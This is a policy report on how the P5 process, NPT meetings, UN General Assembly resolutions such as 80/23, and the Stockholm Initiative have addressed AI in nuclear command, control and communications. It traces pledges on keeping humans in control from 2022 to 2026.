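# How multilateral forums have dealt with AI in nuclear command and control

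## Nuclear command and control, AI, and the forums where states discuss them

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the people, procedures and equipment that warn a government of attack, support its decision on whether to use nuclear weapons, and transmit and carry out the order. All nine nuclear-armed states need some version of it. Armed forces are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) to the systems around it, and since 2022 governments have argued over whether the nuclear-armed states should promise that people will stay in control, and how to word that promise.

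States debate AI in nuclear command and control in several forums with overlapping membership. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) meet in the P5 process, and all parties to the treaty meet in its review cycle. The UN General Assembly votes on resolutions, the REAIM summits (on responsible AI in the military domain) issue their own documents, and the United States has sponsored a Political Declaration on military AI. Some proposed commitments cover only the decision to fire, while others cover the whole chain from sensors to radio links.

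### From a warning to an order

The United States publishes an official outline of its NC3, so the American system serves as the example here. Other states arrange theirs differently and disclose less.

Satellites are the first to detect a missile launched from a silo on another continent. Infrared sensors in geosynchronous orbit, which keeps a satellite in step with the Earth's rotation, pick up the heat of the engines within minutes, according to *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Ground radars at sites such as Alaska, Greenland and the United Kingdom then track the missile. The whole flight takes under thirty minutes, and a missile launched from a submarine close to the coast would take less.

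Raw sensor readings have to become a judgement, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* divides that work into four steps:

1. Surveillance: sensors detect and report the event.
2. Correlation: staff and computers combine the readings with one another and with intelligence.
3. Warning: automated displays show the event, and operators check it by voice with the sensor sites.
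4. Assessment: a commander judges how likely it is that an attack is under way. For North America that is the head of NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command.

The procedure calls for two independent sources that work on different physical principles, typically infrared and radar. A fault in one kind of sensor, or an odd reflection that causes a false reading, should then not affect the other.

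The assessment goes by emergency conference call to the President, the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Advisers set out the likely military results of a nuclear strike and its diplomatic and legal implications. Only the President can authorise a strike. If he does, the order goes out as an authenticated "emergency action message" to missile crews, bombers and submarines over land lines, satellites and radio. Aircraft are ready to relay it if an attack has destroyed the command centres on the ground. Harvey (2024), in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, adds a last function, which is to control whatever forces survive for as long as the war lasts.

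Every part of this chain must meet two competing demands, which Cortino and Murphy describe as the "always/never" requirement. Forces must always be able to carry out a presidential order, in any conditions, and must never launch or detonate a weapon by accident or without such an order. Any change that speeds up the system's response must not make accidental or unauthorized use more likely.

### Where AI could enter

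Computers have been part of nuclear command and control since the 1950s, when the American SAGE network linked early-warning systems to the centres that directed fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. The present dispute concerns AI, which Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, define in this setting as systems that learn from large datasets rather than follow rules a programmer wrote in advance. Engineers can inspect a written rule and test it against cases, but it is much harder to explain why a trained model classified a particular heat signature as a missile.

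AI could enter nuclear command and control earliest at the filtering of sensor data, where a model could distinguish missile launches from fires, sunlight on clouds and civilian rockets faster than a crew can. The armed forces have an obvious interest in this. Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces, told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes the statement, which concerns the analysis of large data streams and does not mention launch decisions. Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons.

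Filtering is difficult because nobody has ever fired a nuclear-armed missile at another state, so a model has to learn what an attack looks like from tests, exercises and simulations. Mennesson and Harjani point out that a system may do well in simulation but struggle in real operations, and that an adversary could corrupt the training data so that the model overlooks a particular threat.

AI could also help assess whether an attack is under way by fusing satellite, radar and intelligence data into one estimate. This may catch patterns that a tired officer would miss, but it could also weaken the safeguard of two independent sensors. An officer who sees separate infrared and radar readings can notice that they disagree, whereas a single fused score may hide the disagreement. Kimball cites a related warning from Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint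 Artificial Intelligence Center, that a cohesive picture assembled by AI may give leaders false confidence in the underlying information.

Kimball describes a President who has little time to choose a response and receives a menu of nuclear and non-nuclear strike options drawn up by algorithms. Software that ranks these options affects the outcome even if a person makes the final choice, because options it leaves out or places last will get little attention in a short conference.

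Relaying the order draws the least discussion. AI could, for example, choose which of the surviving communication links should carry a message. Automated relay is old. Cortino and Murphy describe a 1961 American system that would have launched a missile to broadcast launch codes if commanders could no longer transmit them. Such a relay passes on a decision that somebody has already made. The worry is that attackers could interfere with it. Kimball argues that more software in NC3 gives an attacker more ways in, and that links between nuclear and conventional networks could lead a government to mistake a cyberattack on its conventional forces for an attempt to disable its nuclear ones.

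### Informing a decision and taking it

At each of these points, a person can still decide whether to act on the software's output. AI informs a decision when someone acts on the reading, estimate or recommendation it supplies, whereas a launch is automated when a system's output triggers it without a human order. No government in the debates described here has defended a launch without human authorisation, and Kimball proposes to prevent such launches by keeping early-warning AI physically disconnected from launch authority.

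Most of the disagreement concerns the cases in between. A President might have six minutes to respond to a screen that reads "attack, 97 per cent" and ranks three possible responses. He would legally make the decision, but he would have no independent way to check the figure, and the software would have done most of the analysis behind his choice. Robin Geiss, who heads UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, told reporters in October 2026 that AI was creeping into early warning and reconnaissance and that it was "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control" (ETV Bharat, *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI*, 2026).

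Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output over their own judgement or other evidence, makes the middle ground riskier. Kimball attributes it especially to decision-makers under stress. Mennesson and Harjani suggest it arises because a model's recommendation can look more objective than a colleague's opinion. Neither source cites a test on nuclear warning crews, so the claim about NC3 is inferred from how people behave with machines in general.

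Better software may not solve the problem. If a hypothetical classifier examines 10,000 heat signatures a year and mistakes one in 1,000 for an attack, it produces ten false alarms a year, and crews soon learn to doubt it. If its error rate were a hundred times lower, a false alarm would occur about once in ten years. The officer on duty might never have seen the system make an error, and so might trust the alarm too readily.

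Braulio Fausto, a Mexican diplomat, warned in New York on 29 November 2026 that the speed of AI could compress the time for deliberation and leave fewer chances to defuse a crisis. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that he also granted that AI could identify threats more accurately and help leaders understand a situation better. In principle, faster processing could deliver the assessment earlier and give a President more time to think, but only if governments left the President the minutes saved instead of planning for a quicker response.

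The UN General Assembly took up these concerns in *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution that Mexico proposed and most writers cite by its number, 80/23. The Assembly listed automation bias among the technical limits of AI systems, as something that affects training data and the design of algorithms. This is an odd classification, because the term usually refers to a bias in the human operator, which a flawless algorithm would not remove.

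### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty works

Most of these arguments draw on the NPT, which has been in force since 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), which had all tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. All other parties promise never to acquire one. Article VI commits every party, including the five, to negotiate in good faith on an end to the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline, and states without nuclear weapons have complained for decades that the five have not honoured their commitment. King's College London's *NPT Briefing Book* (2026) counts 191 parties, including North Korea, whose withdrawal in 2003 remains in legal dispute. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Roughly every five years, after several sessions of a Preparatory Committee, the parties hold a Review Conference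 and try to agree on a final document by consensus, so a single state can block it. They last agreed on a substantive document in 2010, and the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all failed to produce one.

### What each kind of text binds a state to

None of the texts these forums have produced on AI in NC3 is a treaty or creates an international legal obligation to keep humans in control. They differ in who has to agree to them and in what a state gives up by joining.

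Among NPT documents, a working paper carries the least political weight. Any party or group of parties to the treaty can submit one to a meeting without anyone else's agreement, and it binds nobody, including its sponsors. It puts their policy on record in their own words, so others can quote it back to them. France, the United Kingdom and the United States made their 2022 pledge on human control in a working paper. A final document of a Review Conference would carry much more political weight because every party present would have accepted it.

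General Assembly resolutions need only a majority, so they are far easier to obtain than consensus among the parties to the NPT. Disarmament drafts go first to the First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security, and then to the full Assembly. The committee passed the two 2025 resolutions on military AI on 6 November, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, and the Assembly adopted them in December. Open disagreement is normal in the committee. A United Nations press release reported that 49 of the 63 texts it adopted that autumn went to a recorded vote. In October 2026 the committee passed a Japanese-led text on nuclear abolition despite votes against it from China and Russia, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). Either state could have blocked the text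 at an NPT Review Conference, where the practice is to decide by consensus.

The easier procedure produces only a recommendation. Although the Assembly "demands" human control over NC3 in 80/23, RSIS notes that the resolution is not legally binding. Assembly decisions cannot oblige a nuclear-armed state to change its command system, but they do take effect within the UN. The closing paragraph of 80/23 put the subject on the agenda for 2026, and Resolution 80/58, on military AI in general, led to a June 2026 meeting in Geneva that Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls the first of its kind under UN auspices. Mennesson and Harjani think 80/23 still matters to nuclear-armed states. They read the votes against it by four of the five nuclear-weapon states as a sign that those states wanted to prevent new expectations about their conduct.

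The UN Secretary-General's reports and policy briefs contain his own recommendations, which states do not vote on. Summit documents, such as those from the REAIM meetings, express the shared view of the governments that endorse them. A government can attend a summit without endorsing its document, in which case it has no legal or political obligation under it. The next REAIM summit is due in Nairobi in April 2027, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. The US Political Declaration works much like a summit document, except that governments can join it at any time without attending a summit. Kimball describes its contents as voluntary guidelines. As its sponsor, the United States could also revise the declaration, and it did so in 2023, removing a clause on nuclear weapons.

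Statements by heads of state, like the one Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in November 2024, last only as long as later leaders stand by them. Domestic law lasts longer. The US Congress declared in 2024 that AI must not compromise the principle that carrying out a President's decision requires positive human actions, but that declaration covers only the United States.

### Main texts and meetings, 2022 to December 2026

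| Date | Text or meeting | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | The five nuclear-weapon states on preventing nuclear war | Joint statement |
| August 2022 | France, the United Kingdom and the United States on responsible practices for nuclear-weapon states | Working paper for the NPT Review Conference |
| February 2023 | First REAIM summit, The Hague | Summit document |
| February and November 2023 | US Political Declaration on military AI, first and revised versions | Political declaration |
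| July 2023 | *A New Agenda for Peace* | Secretary-General's policy brief |
| September 2024 | Second REAIM summit, Seoul | Summit document |
| September 2024 | Pact for the Future | General Assembly resolution |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Leaders' statement |
| 24 December 2024 | Resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain | General Assembly resolution |
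| 1 December 2025 | Resolution 80/23 on AI in NC3 | General Assembly resolution |
| December 2025 | Resolution 80/58 on AI in the military domain | General Assembly resolution |
| February 2026 | Third REAIM summit, A Coruña | Summit document |
| April–May 2026 | NPT Review Conference, with US and Russian statements on human control | National reports; no final document |
| 15–17 June 2026 | Exchange on military AI under resolution 80/58, Geneva | Informal meeting |
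| October 2026 | First Committee debate on AI in nuclear command | National statements |
| November–December 2026 | First Review Conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Treaty meeting |

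## The P5 process and the three-power pledge of 2022

The joint statement of January 2022, the oldest text in this debate, came out of the P5 process, in which the five nuclear-weapon states discuss their nuclear policies with one another. Britain started the process when its defence secretary proposed a meeting of the five in February 2008 at the Conference on Disarmament, the standing negotiating forum in Geneva. Their officials met in London in September 2009. According to the documents in the NPT Briefing Book's *N5/P5 Conferences on Confidence Building and Nuclear Disarmament* (2026), they discussed nuclear doctrines, the verification of disarmament and the response to nuclear accidents, and considered sharing their definitions of nuclear terms.

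### How the process runs and what it has produced

One of the five states coordinates the talks for about a year, calls the meetings and then hands over to the next. Between 2009 and December 2021 the five held ten formal conferences, with working groups and expert meetings in between. They act by consensus. Sahil Shah calls the process "a consultative forum, not a negotiating body" in *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), a commentary from the European Leadership Network, a think tank. It is not the place to seek a treaty on nuclear command and control. At most, the five could use it to agree on a sentence, a definition or a habit of explaining their systems to one another.

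The five take a long time to agree even on definitions. In 2011 they set up a working group, led by China, on a glossary of nuclear terms. They published a first edition for the 2015 Review Conference and endorsed a second in December 2021. They also agreed on a common format for the national reports that each submits to NPT meetings. According to the Arms Control Association, they sent the Review Conference a joint working paper in December 2021 on strategic risk reduction, meaning measures that make nuclear war less likely without cutting the number of weapons.

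King's College London notes that the five issued joint positions regularly until 2016 and have struggled to do so since. Their agreement has sometimes come at other states' expense. In 2019 they jointly restated their opposition to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which most of the world's disarmament campaigners support. Countryman (2025), in *The Potential of the P5 Process*, accuses all five of "studiously ignoring" their duty under Article VI to negotiate on disarmament, while each blames the others.

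### The joint statement of January 2022

On 3 January 2022 the P5 leaders declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", repeating a sentence from Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 joint statement. They added that nuclear weapons, for as long as they exist, should serve to defend, deter aggression and prevent war. They also said that they target none of their weapons at one another or any other state, and restated their Article VI obligation. Russian ambassador Andrey Belousov (2026) told the 2026 Review Conference that Moscow had initiated the text, in his *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*.

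In the one sentence that bears on command and control, each of the five says it intends to maintain and improve its "national measures" against the "unauthorized or unintended use" of its nuclear weapons. A launch caused by a faulty warning model would presumably count as unintended, so the sentence could cover AI. But the leaders mentioned neither AI nor human control, and the phrase "national measures" leaves each government to decide what to do and whether to tell the others. The five have not since agreed on anything closer to a joint position on the subject.

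The statement drew a mixed reply from the New Agenda Coalition, a group of states that press the nuclear powers to disarm. In a response of 25 January 2022, which the NPT Briefing Book reprints, the coalition called the sentence on nuclear war "an important signal" and hoped that more cooperation would follow. It also objected that the five had made disarmament sound conditional on a better security environment, when Article VI contains no such condition. The coalition wrote that risk reduction with no direct link to abolition would "only contribute to the illusion that we can live with nuclear weapons indefinitely". The objection applies equally to the three Western powers' later promise on human control, since a state can keep humans in charge of an arsenal that it never reduces.

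### What France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised

Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks after the leaders' statement. The Review Conference, which the pandemic had delayed, opened in New York on 1 August 2022. Three days earlier, France, the United Kingdom and the United States had submitted their own working paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022).

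The paper described how the three governments were carrying forward the January statement, an account they repeated in a joint statement that the UK government published during the conference. It also offered wording for others to adopt. The three said they were ready to work on "elements of risk reduction that the Review Conference could endorse" and listed nine. The conference ended without a substantive document, so it endorsed none of them.

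In the seventh item, the three governments promise to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise well beyond the launch order because, in the American system at least, everything from the sensors to the commander's assessment informs the President's decision. "Executing" covers the steps from the order to the launch.

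The word "critical" limits the pledge. The three states did not define it, so each decides for itself which actions qualify. A government that let a model discard most heat signatures before any officer saw them could argue that the filtering is routine, because a person still assesses whatever remains. A critic could answer that this person would never see a missile the model had discarded. The pledge's wording offers no way to settle the argument. "Involvement" is also vague, since an officer who approves a machine's estimate without checking it is, in some sense, involved.

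The three governments described the promise as "[c]onsistent with long-standing policy", so it did not require them to change any part of their NC3.

The three powers did not mention AI in the paper. Their promise applies to any kind of automation, and its connection with AI comes from the policy statements made around the same time. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, traces the idea to the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which recommended in January 2021 that key states affirm that only human beings can authorise nuclear use. In its defence AI strategy of June 2022, Britain promised to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", and encouraged other nuclear powers to do the same. The three-power paper followed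 within weeks. That October the Biden administration put nearly the same wording into its Nuclear Posture Review, the periodic statement of American nuclear policy, promising to keep a human "in the loop". In the Pentagon's usage, a weapon has a human in the loop when it can engage only targets that an operator has selected and authorised.

In another item of the paper, which commentators quote less, the three states undertook to keep "a deliberate process allowing leaders sufficient time" to gather information and consider what to do in a crisis. Read strictly, this item would oblige them to leave a leader any minutes that AI saves. It is as vague as the seventh item and gives no figure for how much time is sufficient.

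### Objections to the pledge

Most critics accept the principle but consider it too limited. Kimball calls it "necessary" but "clearly insufficient" to prevent every kind of accident that AI could cause in nuclear command and control. The Arms Control Association adds that the nuclear powers have no agreed definitions or guidelines for using AI tools in nuclear operations and are holding no active talks on how to put the principle into practice. These criticisms fairly describe the pledge's wording, though a state would be unlikely to publish operating rules for its early-warning system in a working paper.

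The European Leadership Network's report *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024) called on the nuclear-weapon states to agree quickly on a moratorium on integrating "high-risk AI models". This would bar some models even under human supervision, whereas the three-power pledge allows a government to install any model as long as people remain in control. It would be difficult to agree on which models are high-risk, and to verify that a rival has kept them out of systems that outsiders may not inspect.

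Disarmament advocates object that such promises make nuclear arsenals look respectable. The three governments seem to have expected this objection, as they wrote that work on risk reduction "does not replace disarmament obligations" and called it a complementary and necessary step. The New Agenda Coalition had already rejected that reasoning in January, except where the steps led directly towards abolition.

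### Why three states and not five

Russia could not have signed the paper because of its opening paragraph. There the three governments condemn "Russia's unprovoked and unlawful war of aggression against Ukraine" and its "reckless nuclear actions", and call on Moscow to return "in words and deeds" to the principles of the January statement, which Russia had signed and says it initiated. Later they reject nuclear rhetoric intended for "military coercion, intimidation or blackmail".

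China's absence is harder to explain, and neither the working paper nor the three governments' August statement gives a reason. To sign, Beijing would have had to join the West in condemning Russia and commit to "transparency of nuclear policy, doctrine, and budgeting", including the publication of modernisation plans. China discloses much less than that. Even in spring 2026, according to Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a newsletter on nuclear policy, China had submitted neither a national report to the coming Review Conference nor any figures for its arsenal. Either condition would probably have been enough to keep China from signing, but both explanations are inferences. The documents contain no sign that China objected to human control itself, and its president endorsed it two years later.

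The war also limited what the five could do together. Shah describes a "major rupture" among them that has deepened since, with the Western members keeping to a policy of no business as usual with Russia. Russian and Western officials would have had to draft a joint sentence on human control together, and Western governments were avoiding that sort of work from February 2022.

### The affirmation by Biden and Xi, 16 November 2024

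China took its position on human control in a bilateral meeting with the United States, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the account that the Arms Control Association quotes, they agreed that it was necessary to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Kimball cites a further sentence in which they stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI carefully and to develop the technology prudently and responsibly.

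Biden and Xi's wording is narrower than that of the three-power paper because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would permit an AI system to assemble all the information on which a leader bases that decision, which the 2022 pledge might not. Agreement between the two largest rivals was still useful, because China had joined no earlier text on the point and others can now cite the affirmation to it.

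The United States and China reached the Lima understanding outside the P5 process. The US commission of 2021 had recommended bilateral discussions of this kind, with China and with Russia, on how AI affects stability in a crisis. China was coordinating the P5 process at the time of the Lima meeting, so it had a ready opportunity to bring the other three states into the understanding. On 4 December 2024, eighteen days after the meeting, it convened experts from the five states in Dubai. In its press release, which the NPT Briefing Book reprints, China said the experts had a candid discussion of nuclear doctrines and agreed that it was timely. It did not mention AI or human control.

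In its published policy, the Trump administration has kept to the substance of the affirmation since Biden left office in January 2025. Its national report to the 2026 Review Conference promised to keep a human "in the loop" in every case, both in informing the President's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons and in carrying them out. Because the promise covers informing a decision, it goes further than the sentence agreed in Lima and stays close to Biden's 2022 posture review. The United States told the conference that it had recently released the report and had held a side event to discuss it.

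The administration has done less on diplomacy. The sentence in its report states national policy and does not refer to China. Kimball writes that diplomatic efforts to advance the principle have stalled under Trump, whose administration wants to speed up the adoption of AI across the armed forces. In December 2025 the United States also voted against resolution 80/23, objecting with France and Britain that it did not mention AI's benefits. These actions do not withdraw the affirmation that the United States and China agreed on in 2024, but according to the Arms Control Association, the two governments were holding no active talks in mid-2026 on what it requires.

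In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, China wrote that humans must "take the ultimate responsibility" and that all relevant weapons systems must be under human control. This statement covers more weapons than the Lima sentence but is less specific about nuclear decisions.

### Russia's position

Russia accepts human control as a principle but resists other states' attempts to define it. It set out its view in a comment on General Assembly resolution 79/239, on military AI, which the Arms Control Association dates to December 2024. Russia called human control over weapons that use AI "an important constraint" and held that the human decision-maker is responsible for the use of force. But it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" and "forms and degree of human involvement" into international agreements, because international law does not define them clearly. This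 objection has some merit, as the problems with "critical" and "involvement" in the Western paper show. But a state that rejects every available term as undefined without proposing its own can delay an agreement indefinitely.

In its national report to the 2026 Review Conference, Russia made public its position on nuclear weapons specifically. The report recalled that under Russian doctrine the President makes the decision to use them. It also said that human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict control by the country's top political and military leaders, and that this stays constant as technology advances. Strategic Simplicity describes this as the first such statement its author had seen from Russia, and as encouraging because it might open a way to agreed language. The statement's scope is unclear, since "the field of nuclear weapons"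 could cover everything from early warning to storage, and "decisive" allows machines any share of the work short of the deciding one. The passage refers to technological progress but does not mention AI.

Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that Russia also made a procedural argument when it voted against resolution 80/23, namely that the General Assembly should not take up the matter before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. That order has some merit, because the five know their own systems and are more likely to discuss weaknesses in private than in front of 193 delegations. A text they had already accepted would also mean more than one the Assembly adopted despite their votes against it.

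Russia coordinated the P5 process in 2023 and 2024 but published no sign that it had raised AI there. According to Strategic Simplicity, Russia made clear in its 2026 report that it will not pursue risk-reduction measures through the group of nuclear-weapon states while the security environment stays as it is. Shah, who follows the talks, gives a slightly softer account, in which Russia, and to a lesser extent China, has resisted agreeing to new measures but has lately been willing to discuss particular tools. Belousov went further in New York in May 2026, saying that relations among the five were in "a deplorable state" and that no model for reducing nuclear danger could work until the causes of their conflict had gone. If the five must discuss AI first, and cannot usefully do so until they have settled their quarrels, the General Assembly would have to wait a very long time. Starting with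 the five, as Russia wants, would also leave out India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons but no seat in the process.

### Whether AI has been on the P5 agenda

P5 meetings are closed, and the coordinator usually publishes a paragraph or two afterwards. The table lists the subjects given in official statements for each term, as reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book.

| Coordinator | Term | Meetings and subjects on record | AI mentioned |
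|---|---|---|---|
| France | September 2020 to 2022 | Paris conference, December 2021: doctrines, strategic risk reduction, glossary, fissile material, nuclear-weapon-free zones, peaceful uses | No |
| United States | 2022 to 2023 | No document in the selection | Not known |
| Russia | 2023 to 2024 | Riyadh, February 2024, and Geneva, July 2024; the press releases give no subjects | Not known |
| China | 2024 to 2025 | Dubai, December 2024: nuclear doctrines | No |
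| United Kingdom | From September 2025 | Two meetings by December 2025: doctrines, perceptions of strategic risk, practical steps to reduce risk | No |

This record cannot settle the matter for the American and Russian terms, but there is better evidence for the British one. In April 2026, seven months into the British term, Shah wrote of "the absence of structured P5 engagement" on how AI is changing relations among nuclear-armed states. He also reported that Britain had been cautious about widening the agenda or having more senior officials attend, because of the war in Ukraine. David Riley, the British ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, reviewed the year for members of parliament on 29 June 2026. The summary in the All-Party Parliamentary Forum on Global Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Arms Control's *After the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) does not mention AI, although its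 section on nuclear risk reduction covers crisis communications, transparency and exchanges on doctrine.

No official statement in this record lists AI on the agenda of any P5 meeting from 2022 to mid-2026. An official may well have raised it during a discussion of strategic risk, but a short press release would not show that. The five states have no joint text on AI in nuclear command and control. Each has separately affirmed some form of human control, which the Arms Control Association describes as a "broad but loose consensus".

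Experts outside government have gone further than the officials. Two research organisations, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and the Strategic Foresight Group, have run the Normandy P5 Initiative since 2021. It brings together non-government specialists from the five countries, who devoted a session to AI and NC3 in Geneva in December 2023. The Geneva Centre's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024) records an online meeting on the subject in June 2024, and the centre's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025) followed in February 2025. These meetings commit no government, but they let specialists try out wording that officials could later take up if someone passes it on. Shah doubts that this happens reliably and wants the organisers of unofficial talks to brief the five governments directly.

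He also proposed that Britain secure agreement to bring technologists into the delegations and perhaps to set up a working group on AI, which could work towards common minimum standards for human control. The British government instead used its statement, *This treaty has been a truly vital pillar of international peace*, to back an American proposal for multilateral talks on strategic stability among the five. Kimball reports that Washington named transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing as the subjects. France was due to take over as coordinator in the summer of 2026. Alice Spilman of BASIC, a British think tank, told the parliamentary forum that Britain should work with France to carry the risk-reduction measures forward.

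## The Stockholm Initiative's risk-reduction proposals

The Stockholm Initiative for Nuclear Disarmament, a group of states without nuclear weapons, pressed the five nuclear-weapon states to take modest steps towards disarmament while the five held their own talks. In 2020 it voiced a general concern about new technology, and in 2025 it asked the five to commit to human control over nuclear decisions. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already held that position in writing for almost three years, so the group seems to have got the idea from them.

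### Who the members are and why Sweden convened them

Ministers from 16 states launched the initiative in Stockholm in June 2019, according to the Government of Sweden's *Stockholm Initiative for Nuclear Disarmament*. The members were Argentina, Canada, Ethiopia, Finland, Germany, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Japan, South Korea and the five members then in NATO relied on US nuclear weapons for their defence.

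Sweden wanted to reduce polarisation among the parties to the NPT. The 2015 Review Conference had failed, and the nuclear-weapon states had reacted badly to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which most other states voted to adopt in 2017. In an April 2019 working paper, Sweden proposed that the next Review Conference reaffirm the disarmament commitments of 2000 and 2010, declare that a nuclear war cannot be won, and adopt a package of "realistic measures".

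The group's "stepping stones" method asks for limited actions that the nuclear-weapon states might accept now and that could make larger ones possible later. BASIC, a British think tank, helped develop it. According to *High-level meeting in Stockholm injects life into the NPT nuclear disarmament commitments*, published by PNND, a network of parliamentarians who support disarmament, the aim was to engage the nuclear-armed states on the security reasons they give for keeping their weapons. Paul Ingram, then BASIC's director, said this required "a good dose of strategic empathy".

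In *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Sarah Ruth Opatowski of UNIDIR compared official risk-reduction proposals from 2015 to 2024 and found that the nuclear-weapon states give more attention to arms control, while states without nuclear weapons concentrate on cuts in deployed weapons and stockpiles. Among proposals on how to handle existing forces, the nuclear-weapon states most often mention de-targeting, which means not aiming missiles at anyone in peacetime. The other states more often raise de-alerting, which means making weapons take longer to launch. The Stockholm Initiative has asked for hotlines between the nuclear powers, which those powers tend to favour, and also for cuts and lower alert levels.

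Some disarmament supporters distrusted this approach from the start. In *Nuclear Diplomacy Crossroads*, a BASIC report, Paul and Ingram (2023) describe critics who thought the initiative distracted from the TPNW and, by making only modest requests, retreated from what the nuclear-weapon states had promised in 2000 and 2010. Others doubted it could add anything to the work of older groups such as the New Agenda Coalition. Paul and Ingram answer that, unlike those groups, it worked through foreign ministers and used the stepping-stones method. The initiative's members have repeated in their papers that the older commitments remain valid.

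### The stepping stones of 2020

The ministers adopted 22 proposals in Berlin in February 2020 and later submitted them to the Review Conference. The Stockholm Initiative's *Stepping stones for advancing nuclear disarmament* (2020) asked the United States and Russia to extend New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear forces, and all the nuclear-weapon states to reduce their arsenals and the role of nuclear weapons in their policies. Nineteen other states supported the paper.

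Only one of the proposals links new technology to nuclear command and control. The ministers called for a "structured dialogue" on nuclear risks, including ways to limit vulnerabilities arising from "disruptive technologies and cyber threats, e.g. on command and control". They did not mention AI or human control. They addressed the call to "Nuclear-Weapon States and Nuclear Possessor States", so it also covered the nuclear-armed states that the NPT does not recognise as nuclear powers.

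The same proposal included "extending decision-times in crisis". This is directly relevant to the later argument about AI, because a promise of human control does not by itself give a President more time to question a warning.

The ministers also asked the nuclear-weapon states to reverse the "entanglement" of conventional and nuclear systems, which arises, for example, when the same satellite serves both kinds of forces.

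The group's NATO members also had a more immediate interest. The European Leadership Network's *Getting P5 strategic risk reduction right* reports that many NATO states without nuclear weapons wanted the P5 to go beyond talking among themselves and take concrete measures to prevent a nuclear exchange on European soil.

### The risk-reduction package of 2022

Switzerland led the drafting of a second Stockholm Initiative paper, *A nuclear risk reduction package* (2022), which was the group's first working paper to mention AI. The group adopted it in 2021 and reissued it on 12 August 2022, during the Review Conference. By then 31 states, including all 16 members, had put their names to it.

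The members wanted the conference to encourage the five nuclear-weapon states to discuss new technologies, "for instance in a working group". The states would discuss how to make digital technologies, notably cyber tools, AI and machine learning, less likely to create new nuclear risks or worsen existing ones. They would also consider how some technologies might lessen risks. Elsewhere in the package, the members called for more research on how AI could affect nuclear risks, but they did not ask any government to keep humans in control.

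That omission is notable because France, the United Kingdom and the United States had submitted their pledge on human control two weeks earlier. The group could have welcomed the pledge or asked China and Russia to match it. The members may have reissued the paper mainly to add supporters, and so had little reason to revise the text.

The package was more ambitious about procedure. The members asked the conference to make nuclear risk reduction a standing item in the next review cycle, with co-facilitators from both nuclear-weapon states and other states. The co-facilitators would have led discussions between the formal sessions and reported to each meeting of the Preparatory Committee. The members also suggested a UN body, such as a group of governmental experts, to work out specific measures. These proposals would have given states without nuclear weapons a regular place to ask how the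 five nuclear-weapon states were using AI, which the closed P5 process does not offer.

The parties adopted none of this because Russia blocked the conference's final document. Paul and Ingram still treat the draft as the best available evidence of what states might accept. The draft contained specific commitments on risk reduction and would have had the nuclear-weapon states intensify dialogue on their doctrines and arsenals. According to the European Leadership Network's *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore*, it also called on states to "intensify" regular dialogue on how emerging technologies affect nuclear risks. The Stockholm Initiative cited that call in 2025 without mentioning that the conference had never adopted it.

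### How the war in Ukraine divided the members

Most members wanted to condemn Russia's invasion in the group's opening statement to the 2022 conference. Indonesia, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan objected that this would abandon the neutrality the group needed when dealing with the nuclear-weapon states. They let the statement go ahead without their names.

Paul and Ingram discussed the consequences with officials and experts at a roundtable in January 2023. Some participants thought the group could no longer do much to draw Russia into dialogue because most members had chosen to confront it and Sweden was joining NATO. Others replied that Russia had broken international law so seriously that states had to challenge it. Member governments did not share the pessimism about the group's prospects, and some that had not joined the statement still wanted the initiative to succeed.

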